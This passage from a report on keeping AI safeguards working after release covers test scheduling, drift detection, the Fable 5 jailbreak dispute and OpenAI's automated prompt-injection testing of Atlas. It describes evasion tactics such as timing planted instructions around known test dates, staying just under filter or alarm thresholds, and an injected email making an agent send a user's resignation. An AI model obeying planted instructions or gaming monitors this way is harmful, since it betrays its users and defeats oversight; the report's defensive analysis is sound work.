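Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*C*/(*hD*)).

If a test costs $20,000, a break occurs about once every ten weeks (*h* = 0.1), and each break costs $40,000 a week, the best interval between tests is about 3.2 weeks.

| Weeks between tests | Testing, per week | Undetected breaks, per week | Total |
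|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| 3.2 | $6,250 | $6,400 | $12,650 |
| 6 | $3,333 | $12,000 | $15,333 |
| 13 | $1,538 | $26,000 | $27,538 |

Nobody knows *h* and *D* precisely, but because of the square root, errors in estimating them have a smaller effect on *T*. An operator that gets *h* wrong by a factor of four gets *T* wrong by a factor of two, which raises its costs only 25% above the minimum. It can start with a guess and correct it as it learns how often its tests find something.

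The formula treats every break as a separate loss. If a second break adds no harm while the first is still open, the best interval in the example is slightly longer, about 3.6 weeks.

A test that misses breaks changes the answer more. If each test finds an existing break with probability *s*, independently of earlier tests, a break lasts *T*(1/*s* − 1/2) weeks on average, and the best interval becomes

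*T* = √(*C*/(*hD*(1/*s* − 1/2))).

With *s* = 0.5, the operator should test every 1.8 weeks. This schedule works only if a later test has a real chance of finding what an earlier one missed, and a test that repeats a fixed list of attacks rarely does.

Cheaper tests should run more often. If an automated check costs $200 and finds the same kinds of break, the first formula gives an interval of about two days. An operator can run automated checks every day or two and pay human testers every few weeks to look for what the checks can't find. The automated checks will leave fewer breaks for the human testers, which lengthens the best interval between human tests.

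When a safeguard decays steadily, the same calculation applies with the weekly growth in losses in place of *hD*. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the fixed detector's miss rate grew by about 0.14 percentage points a week. If a service received 1,000 jailbreak attempts a week and each miss cost $100, its weekly losses would grow by about $136 each week. If a test and retraining together cost $20,000, the service should do both about every 17 weeks. With ten times as many attempts, the interval would fall to just over five weeks.

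Safeguards in the same system can need validating at different intervals. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model an arms race in which attackers and defenders both keep improving. In their model, detection loses value as attackers improve, so the defender has to keep rebuilding it, while removing a dangerous capability from the system protects against attackers of any skill. Their numbers are illustrative and don't show how fast detection loses value in practice. The model does support testing a learned filter more often than a permission rule, provided nothing around that rule has changed.

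### Keeping the dates secret

The formula assumes that breaks appear at random times, but attackers who know the schedule can choose when to start. An attacker who finds a jailbreak the day before a test can wait a day to see whether the testers find it too. One who starts just after a test can expect a full interval before the next test, instead of half. If every attacker did this, the second term in the formula would double to *hDT*. In the example, the best interval would fall to 2.2 weeks and the lowest possible cost would rise from about $12,600 a week to $17,900.

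Attackers who know the test dates could avoid the tests completely. Suppose someone can edit a document that a company's assistant reads. They could plant an instruction after each test and remove it before the next, and the tests would never find it, however often the company ran them.

The operator can avoid both problems by dividing the calendar into equal periods and secretly picking a random test date in each. Attackers who don't know when the last test was can't time their attacks. The irregular gaps raise the cost slightly, because a break that appears at a random moment lasts 58% of a period on average instead of 50%. With the best period for this schedule, about 2.9 weeks, the example's cost is $13,700 a week, much less than with known dates.

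The dates also have to stay secret after the test. If a wave of repairs always follows within a day, attackers will learn that a test has just happened and that the next is probably some time away. The operator can mix these repairs with routine updates, unless a break is dangerous enough to need fixing at once. Keeping the date from the team that maintains the system also prevents them from tightening the settings for test week and loosening them afterwards. The argument for secret dates rests on this reasoning and on the experience of police and coast guard patrols, not on a trial with AI systems.

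### Events that call for a test at once

Scheduled tests suit breaks that could appear at any time, but some events raise the chance of a break so sharply that waiting for the next test is a mistake. Let *q* be the chance that an event has caused a break, and *w* the number of weeks until the next scheduled test. Testing immediately is worthwhile if *qDw* is more than *C*. With the figures above and three weeks to wait, a full test is worthwhile if *q* is above about 17%, and the $200 automated check if *q* is above about 0.2%. An operator should therefore run the automated check after almost any change, and the full test after larger changes.

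| Event | What may have changed | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or further training of the old one | Refusals, and resistance to every kind of attack | The full set of attacks and borderline legitimate requests |
| New tool or wider permissions | The damage a hijacked agent can do | Attacks that aim to misuse the new tool |
| New data source, or new people who can edit an old one | Who can plant instructions | Prompt injection through that source |
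| Changed filter or policy | Blind spots and false positives | Requests near the boundary of the new rule |
| Published attack | The skill an attacker needs | The attack itself and variations on it |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives reasons for most of this list. Further training can remove safeguards, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that this can happen even when the new training data are entirely harmless. A new document store may contain planted or outdated material. A new tool may come with more access than its task needs. Natanzi and Tang also point out that text that is harmless to a chatbot can be dangerous to an agent that can write to a database, so a test passed before the agent gained that power is weak evidence that it is still safe.

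A newly published attack is a reason to test early. It is easy to overlook because nothing inside the system has changed, but all companies with products built on the same model face it on the same day. The first test can be quick because the operator only needs to know whether the attack works on its own system. A sudden change in how people use the system is another reason to test early, if the operator's monitoring detects it.

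Companies that rent a model may not know when it has changed. In 2023, OpenAI let developers stay on a dated version of a model, but according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* it kept each version for only a few months. Developers can plan a full test for each time they have to switch versions. If a provider offers no fixed versions, they can send the same few hundred requests every day and compare the results with the previous day's, allowing for random variation.

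### Rules for medical software that changes

Medical regulators already have to deal with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Mirto and colleagues report that this guidance is final, but that the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a nonbinding draft. In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation legally requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and keep records. Further EU guidance explains how those duties fit with the AI Act, but isn't legally binding.

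Operators of chatbots and agents could usefully copy the FDA's idea. Before release, an operator would list the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the results that would block it. Staff would then find it harder to skip a test because an update seemed minor or a deadline was close. The jump from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in Franco's results suggests that a minor version number is a poor reason to skip a test.

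Such a plan covers only changes that the operator makes. It would not have helped with McFadden and colleagues' detectors, which failed because the attacker gained new material while the detectors stayed the same. The European duty to monitor is closer to what an operator needs in that situation, because it applies even when the manufacturer has changed nothing.

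## Detecting changes in users' strategies

An operator that monitors its system after release will often notice a change in traffic before it knows the cause. Suppose a filter that usually flags about 100 sessions a day starts to flag 115. Chemistry students may be revising for an exam, which is a new legitimate use. The operator may have updated the filter, so it now flags requests it used to pass. Or users may have changed their approach in response to the system's rules, which is called strategy drift. The operator might need to loosen the filter in the first case, correct the update in the second and look for a new attack in the third.

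### Ruling out a change in the system

It is easiest to check the system first, by sending it the same set of tasks every day and counting the refusals. Running the set many times on one day shows how much the count varies by chance. If the system refuses 200 of 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 4, a later count of 205 could easily be due to chance, but a count of 220 would mean that the system has almost certainly changed.

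Agents complicate this check. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory may change from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. Daily tests on a fresh copy would miss such a change, so the operator should also test copies that have built up memory through use.

If the operator has kept some old requests, it can also run them through an updated filter to measure how much of a rise in flagged requests comes from the update. Suppose the old filter flagged 1.0% of last month's requests and the new filter flags 1.5% of this month's. If the new filter flags 1.4% of last month's requests, the update accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the rise, and changes in what people send account for the other 0.1.

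### Telling new uses from new strategies

New legitimate uses and strategy drift can be hard to tell apart because both come from users. Timing gives one clue, since a response to a rule should follow a change in the rule. But attackers also respond to other events, such as model releases. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, which it accuses of copying Claude, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, even though no safeguard had prompted the move.

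An operator can get better evidence by introducing a new rule for a random half of accounts. An exam season affects both halves equally, but a response to the rule should appear mainly in the half that has it. The comparison is less clear if users in one half post their new methods online and users in the other half copy them.

Strategy drift also doesn't prove bad intent. If a system keeps refusing a nurse's questions about overdoses, the nurse may learn to mention the hospital every time. The nurse is adapting to the system's rules, but the right remedy is to fix the false positives. If many honest users start doing the same, mentioning a hospital will no longer help show who is asking.

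### What to record

Counting flags alone would not be enough to answer most of these questions. Each record in the table below can show that users' strategies are changing, but it can also change for a harmless reason.

| Record | Possible strategy drift | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 sessions, by type of harm | Attackers are trying a new approach | A news event or exam has made a topic popular |
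| Near-misses, which score just below the filter's threshold | Attackers have learned where the threshold is | A new legitimate use resembles misuse |
| Retries after a refusal | Attackers are working out what the filter reacts to | The filter is blocking honest people, who rephrase |
| Accounts linked by payment method or timing | One group is spreading its work across many accounts | Colleagues share a company card |
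| Clusters of similar requests | A jailbreak is circulating | A teacher has set the same task for a whole class |

Near-misses are useful because their number can change even when the number of flags stays the same. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores 0.8 or more, and 1% of sessions usually score between 0.7 and 0.8. If that share doubles while the shares on either side stay the same, some users have probably learned to stop just short of the threshold. A new legitimate topic would usually produce a wider spread of scores.

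Clusters and linked accounts can expose abuse that is invisible in any one conversation. In the copying campaigns, Anthropic saw requests that looked harmless individually, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. The pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Moonshot, another of the accused companies, used several types of account to make them harder to connect, and one reseller mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. An operator that relied on only one kind of link could have missed this activity.

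### Adding up small rises

An alarm that looks at one day at a time tends to miss a modest rise that lasts. A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, carries each day's excess forward instead. If *x*ₜ is the number of flags on day *t*, μ is the baseline and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, the running total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*).

The total never falls below zero, so a quiet month can't build up credit that hides a later rise.

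Suppose the baseline is 100 flags a day with a standard deviation of 10, the allowance is 5, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 50. If flags rise to 115 a day, the total grows by 10 a day and the alarm sounds on day 5. An alarm that sounds only when a single day reaches 130 would have about a 29% chance of sounding in those five days. But a patient attacker who raises flags to exactly 104 a day can stay hidden, because the total never leaves zero while flags stay below 105.

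Real counts vary from day to day, so even the patient attacker's activity will eventually coincide with a run of high counts and trigger an alarm. The next table gives the average wait for an alarm, including the wait for a false alarm when traffic hasn't changed. It assumes that daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Average flags per day | Cumulative sum | Single-day alarm at 130 |
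|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 930 days | 740 days |
| 104 | 60 days | 215 days |
| 115 | 6 days | 15 days |

The cumulative sum detects both rises sooner, with fewer false alarms. The single-day alarm is still useful for catching a short burst, because one day at 140 sets it off but adds only 35 to the running total.

Reducing the allowance from 5 to 2 would cut the average time to detect a rise to 104 flags a day from 60 days to about 19, but false alarms would come about every 100 days instead of every 930. The operator could also run a separate detector for each type of request. Four extra flags a day are hard to see among 100 but obvious in a category that normally has two. However, 200 detectors that each gave a false alarm every 930 days would together give one about every five days.

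When setting a baseline, the operator should compare weekdays with weekdays and weekends with weekends, because many services are quieter on weekends. It should also count flags per session, since a growing service collects more flags even if nobody changes their behaviour. If the operator recalculates the baseline every month, an attacker can raise the daily count by four flags each month and the operator will accept each increase as normal, even though the total reaches 48 extra flags a day after a year. A second baseline, fixed at release, would show the total increase.

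### Comparing whole distributions

A cumulative sum of all flags cannot detect a change in their mix. Suppose a system usually raises 100 flags a day, 50 for fiction, 30 for code and 20 for translation, and one day they split 30, 30 and 40. The total hasn't changed, but a chi-squared test can detect the shift. For each category, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. Here the results add up to 400/50 + 0 + 400/20 = 28. Chance alone would produce a sum above 6 only about 5% of the time.

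For a numerical measure such as the filter's score, the operator can use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of sessions at or below each possible score in two periods and takes the largest gap. It can reveal a build-up just below the threshold that leaves the average score almost unchanged. But such tests become too sensitive on a large service. With a million sessions in each period, a gap of about 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, and ordinary traffic varies more than that. The operator therefore also has to decide how large a gap is worth investigating.

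Both tests require someone to choose which periods to compare. An adaptive window chooses them automatically. It keeps a stretch of recent data and repeatedly checks whether an older part and a newer part have clearly different averages. If they do, it reports a change and drops the older part. The window grows while traffic is stable, which makes it better at finding small changes, and shrinks after a sudden change. The operator therefore doesn't have to guess whether attackers will adapt over hours or months. But once the older data is dropped, new data is compared only with the new level of abuse, so the operator also needs a fixed baseline for comparison.

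### Grouping conversations without reading them all

These detectors count only what the operator has already thought to count. To find something unexpected, staff have to look at what people are asking for, but a large service has far too many conversations to read, and many are private. The best-documented solution is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built at Anthropic.

Clio takes a sample of conversations, and a model summarises each one, leaving out personal details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups those that are close together. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then gives each remaining group a title and a short description, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see a map of the groups, which they can colour by growth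 rate, among other things. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it removes two of these protections by keeping small groups and skipping the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts. In this form, Clio found a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. It also found accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play but whose messages differed too much to be found by searching for matching text. Staff investigated both groups and removed the accounts.

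Clio can also show where a safety classifier makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed (the correlation was 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The comparison assumes the model's ratings are correct, so it can't reveal a type of misuse that both the model and the classifiers miss.

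Clio's more basic weakness in detecting strategy drift is that it finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and warn that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A lone expert with a new jailbreak may therefore go unnoticed until other people copy it.

The tool's descriptions can also be misleading. Anthropic (2026), which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, let three outside research groups use it and found that the results depended on how the groups worded their questions. Errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will find one. An operator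 looking for drift should therefore allow the answer "nothing notable" and keep its questions the same over time.

Changing the model that writes the summaries can also cause apparent drift. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep updating Clio to use the latest Claude models. These upgrades should improve Clio, but they could also rearrange the groups even if users' behavior stays the same. Running the old and new models on the same sample would show how much of a change comes from the upgrade.

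### When a fall in flags is bad news

Every method described so far depends on the operator noticing something, but an attack that gets past every check produces no flag. Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a week and its filter catches 95% of them, so it flags 950 and the other 50 succeed. Two things might happen next.

- Half the attackers give up. The filter catches 475 of the remaining 500 attacks, and 25 succeed.
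- Half the attackers switch to a new jailbreak that the filter catches only 5% of the time. It flags 475 of the old attacks and 25 of the new ones, and 500 attacks succeed.

Flags fall to 475 in the first case and 500 in the second, but the second has 20 times as many successful attacks. An operator that judged its safeguards by the number of flags would see an improvement in both cases.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations can help, because a conversation's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether the filter flagged it. But misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a successful attack, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At two minutes each, that would take about 1,000 hours.

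The operator can save time by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If reviewers read a session with probability *r*, an attack they find in it counts as 1/*r* attacks. For example, if they read one in ten near-misses and one in 10,000 other sessions, an attack counts as 10 if they find it among the near-misses and as 10,000 if they find it elsewhere. The estimated total is right on average, but one discovery can raise it by 10,000, so it is too unstable to track small weekly changes.

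Operators can measure how well their monitoring works by planting test cases. Staff send known attacks through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the reviewers which ones, and record how many the monitoring catches and how quickly. If it catches 40 of 50, the true detection rate for attacks like these is probably between 66% and 90%. The test gives little information about attacks that nobody on the staff has thought of. The operator also has to remove the planted cases from its statistics, or it will mistake them for drift.

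The third remedy is to use reports from outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public information among the company's ways of finding misuse, along with its own tools and enforcement staff. Comparing two sources can also give a rough estimate of how many operations both have missed. Suppose the operator's tools find 60 abusive operations, outsiders report 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The tools found 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If they find 60% of all operations, there are about 100 in total, and 32 are on neither list. This assumes that the two sources find operations independently, but careless operations are easier for everyone to spot, so the true total is probably higher.

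### What deployed systems have shown

Publicly shared jailbreaks give the clearest view of how users' strategies change over time. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 28 accounts that kept refining their prompts over more than 100 days, and one highly effective prompt that stayed online for more than 240 days. Sharing also moved gradually from online communities to websites that collect prompts, so an operator that watched only the original forums would have seen less and less of it. The study covers early models and leaves out prompts that people kept private.

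More recent evidence comes mainly from AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group placed articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, and the Russian group got around this rule in an ordinary way, by using a VPN, which makes users appear to be connecting from somewhere else.

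An earlier report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), contains better evidence of people studying a platform's defences. It describes a group in China that used ChatGPT to edit its own work reports, which discussed ways to avoid detection on Facebook, such as keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that Facebook would not connect them. OpenAI learned about the strategy because the group entered it into ChatGPT, which a more careful group would not do. The plans also concerned Facebook's defences rather than OpenAI's.

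Operators see only part of what such groups do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity rarely stays on one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. To an operator, a user who moves the harmful part of a job elsewhere can look like one who has stopped. Sometimes a small clue reveals more of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts uncovered a much larger operation built around a supposed think tank.

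Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks to fraud. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one case, which involved copying a model, concerned Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This might be because their safeguards work well, because attackers had less time with these newer models, or because the people who misused them were better at hiding.

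Readers can't tell which, because the companies report what they caught but don't appear to publish what share of misuse they detect or how long detection takes. For example, the Iranian group's articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, but Antoniuk doesn't say when OpenAI banned the group's accounts, so readers can't tell how long the accounts went undetected. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's copying campaign, which produced more than 13 million exchanges, while the campaign was still running, but doesn't say how long it had been running. Companies could fill part of this gap by publishing results from planted test cases, without revealing how their detectors work.

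Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. When Anthropic shared its grouped data with the three research teams, it removed or edited descriptions of how users got around safeguards. This was reasonable because those descriptions could help attackers, but they are also the best evidence of strategy drift. The removals and edits affected less than 5% of groups in each study.

### Privacy and wrongly suspected users

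The records that reveal changes in users' strategies can also expose honest users. Linking accounts requires examining who pays for them and when they are active, and replaying old requests requires storing them. Grouping tools reduce the number of conversations that people read, but researchers disagree about how well these tools protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio, one such tool, on their own machines and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted.

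Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users from the data it planned to publish, and they identified nobody. Anthropic considers attacks like the one in *CLIOPATRA* possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit is most informative when auditors assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today. They want mathematical guarantees of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues considered difficult to apply to written descriptions. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies. That will protect users better in research, but the same change in safety monitoring would make small groups of attackers harder to find.

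Honest people can also come under suspicion because they resemble attackers. Journalists and people in censored countries use VPNs, students share networks, and a popular prompt can make thousands of strangers look coordinated. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest people. Before Anthropic bans an account on the basis of Clio's groups, authorised staff review the conversations. This protects users from a wrongful ban but means a stranger may read what an innocent person wrote.

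To limit how many conversations staff read, an operator can start with counts that contain no text, then move to grouped summaries, and open individual conversations only when the earlier steps give a specific reason. Staff will then read fewer innocent people's conversations but take longer to recognise a new attack. The operator can accept that delay when users are seeking rude poems, but it has a stronger case for looking sooner when they are seeking help with biological weapons, provided it limits who can look and how long it keeps the records.

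## Repairing a broken safeguard

When an operator learns of a working attack, it has to act quickly without making the system useless to everyone else. A sensible order of work is:

1. Confirm the report by reproducing the attack on the current system, and record how many attempts it takes.
2. Rate its severity, mainly by how much it gives attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere.
3. Contain it by restricting the affected subject, tool or accounts while staff work on a repair.
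4. Fix the weakness, for example by retraining a filter or removing a permission.
5. Test the repaired system on the attack, on variations of it and on legitimate requests that resemble it.
6. Loosen whatever the operator tightened in haste.

If the possible harm is very large, the operator should contain the attack before it finishes rating the attack's severity. Operators can easily neglect the last step, checking that the repair hasn't made answers worse for legitimate users, because a missed attack may make the news, while a nurse who gets a poor answer usually just goes elsewhere.

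### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went through most of these steps with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. It launched the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of trusted organisations could use. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this disruptive.

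Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic expected this to catch some harmless requests, and said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

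*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard that gave users no notice when it weakened the model's answers to requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document. Within hours, researchers, including safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, were complaining that they could get a deliberately worse answer without knowing it. The company apologised the day after the launch and said it would make these limits visible. Hidden limits are also harder to repair, because users can't report a false positive they don't notice.

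On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

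The model came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic doesn't say how many more. On a service with a million coding sessions a day, even a half-percentage-point rise in false positives would send 5,000 more sessions a day to the weaker model. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier will do against others.

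### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government acted on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could get round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that a narrow, potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the findings, denied that it was a jailbreak at all and said that defenders need these capabilities (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*).

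Anthropic's main evidence comes from running the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. This is good evidence that the reported answers gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced, which a government worried about cyberattacks would want to know. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, and Anthropic itself showed Moussouris the findings.

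The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle the question either, because by then Anthropic had both trained the new classifier and offered officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these the "safety margin". It calls an attack that reaches only this margin a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. A wide margin gives the operator a chance to notice and repair a weakness before attackers reach anything dangerous, but it also blocks more requests from legitimate users. Outsiders who hear only that someone got past the safeguards can't tell whether the attack went beyond the margin.

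### A proposed scale of severity

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's early version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, scores a jailbreak on four factors.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts can work much faster, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
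| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain goes straight to level 0. Staff can raise the level afterwards, for instance if no quick repair exists or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another open weakness, but they can't lower it.

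Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. Severity can therefore fall without any repair. It can also rise overnight if someone publishes a secret technique, so operators should periodically re-rate open cases. Going by Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would presumably be at level 0.

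The draft has two weaknesses. First, it adds the scores, so a public trick of little use can get the same total as a secret technique that would greatly help an expert. Being able to raise a level only partly solves this. Second, the baseline for capability gain rises whenever a developer releases a stronger model. Anthropic compared Fable 5 partly with its own Opus 4.8, and a developer that always did this could make each new jailbreak look mild even as its models became much more dangerous. Also scoring capability gain against a baseline from a fixed date, such as the start of the year, would show the total change.

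### Containing an attack without closing the service

When a classifier flags a request as suspicious, sending it to a weaker model is a useful alternative to refusing it. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only the help that the weaker model would have given anyway.

An example with invented figures shows how much less a narrow restriction can harm users than a full suspension. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which 50,000 concern cybersecurity and 20 use a new bypass. Suppose also that a weaker answer does a legitimate user 1 unit of harm, and no answer does 10. Moving every cybersecurity session to a weaker model then does about 50,000 units of harm a day. If this stops 18 of the 20 attacks, it is worthwhile when each attack would do more than about 2,800 units of harm. Suspending the whole service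 does about 10 million units of harm a day and stops only two more attacks, so the additional harm is justified only if each attack would do more than about 5 million units.

Falling back to a weaker model works only when that model can't do the same harm. It would have little value against requests for abusive messages, which almost any model can write. It also makes usefulness harder to measure, since an operator that weighs security against completed sessions has to decide whether a session with a weaker answer counts as completed.

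An operator can contain a problem narrowly only if it has built the controls beforehand. Anthropic could divert requests by subject but couldn't separate users by nationality, so an order about some users led to an outage for all users. Before release, an operator should check that it can switch off a single tool, subject, region or type of account, and should practise doing so.

### Loosening the safeguards again

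Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The block made Fable 5 less useful to people with ordinary questions about their health or coursework, and to doctors and biologists.

Anthropic narrowed the block on 7 August. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. They created new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Users could get Fable 5's help with lab results and symptoms. Questions about virology, toxicology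 and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

Anthropic gives the 85% figure but doesn't say what share of harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened security. An operator that publishes either measure should publish both.

The biology block lasted about two months in its original form. To stop emergency restrictions from becoming permanent by default, an operator can give each one a review date and a person who has to justify keeping it. That person needs figures on how many legitimate users the restriction affects.

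A repair also needs retesting when the model changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with new safeguards for business customers. Franco found it easier to attack than Fable 5.

### OpenAI's repair loop for its browser agent

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 after an outsider found the weakness. OpenAI has tried to find weaknesses in Atlas before outsiders do. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the method.

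OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker, rewarding it when its attacks worked. Before settling on an attack, the model can test a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, see all of the agent's actions and private reasoning, and revise the draft several times. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over them.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps.

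When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, concentrating on the attacks that currently beat it. Staff also use records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and the software around it. If they see a new technique in real use, they can add it to the same process. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent retrained in this way.

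OpenAI explains its method but doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much the retraining helped. A single automated attacker may keep finding similar attacks, so OpenAI would probably find more weaknesses by using several attackers, as Jain and colleagues did.

OpenAI doesn't expect to finish this work, because it considers prompt injection, like scams against people, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It therefore also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions. These precautions limit the damage from attacks that the company hasn't found yet.

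### How well repairs cover new attacks

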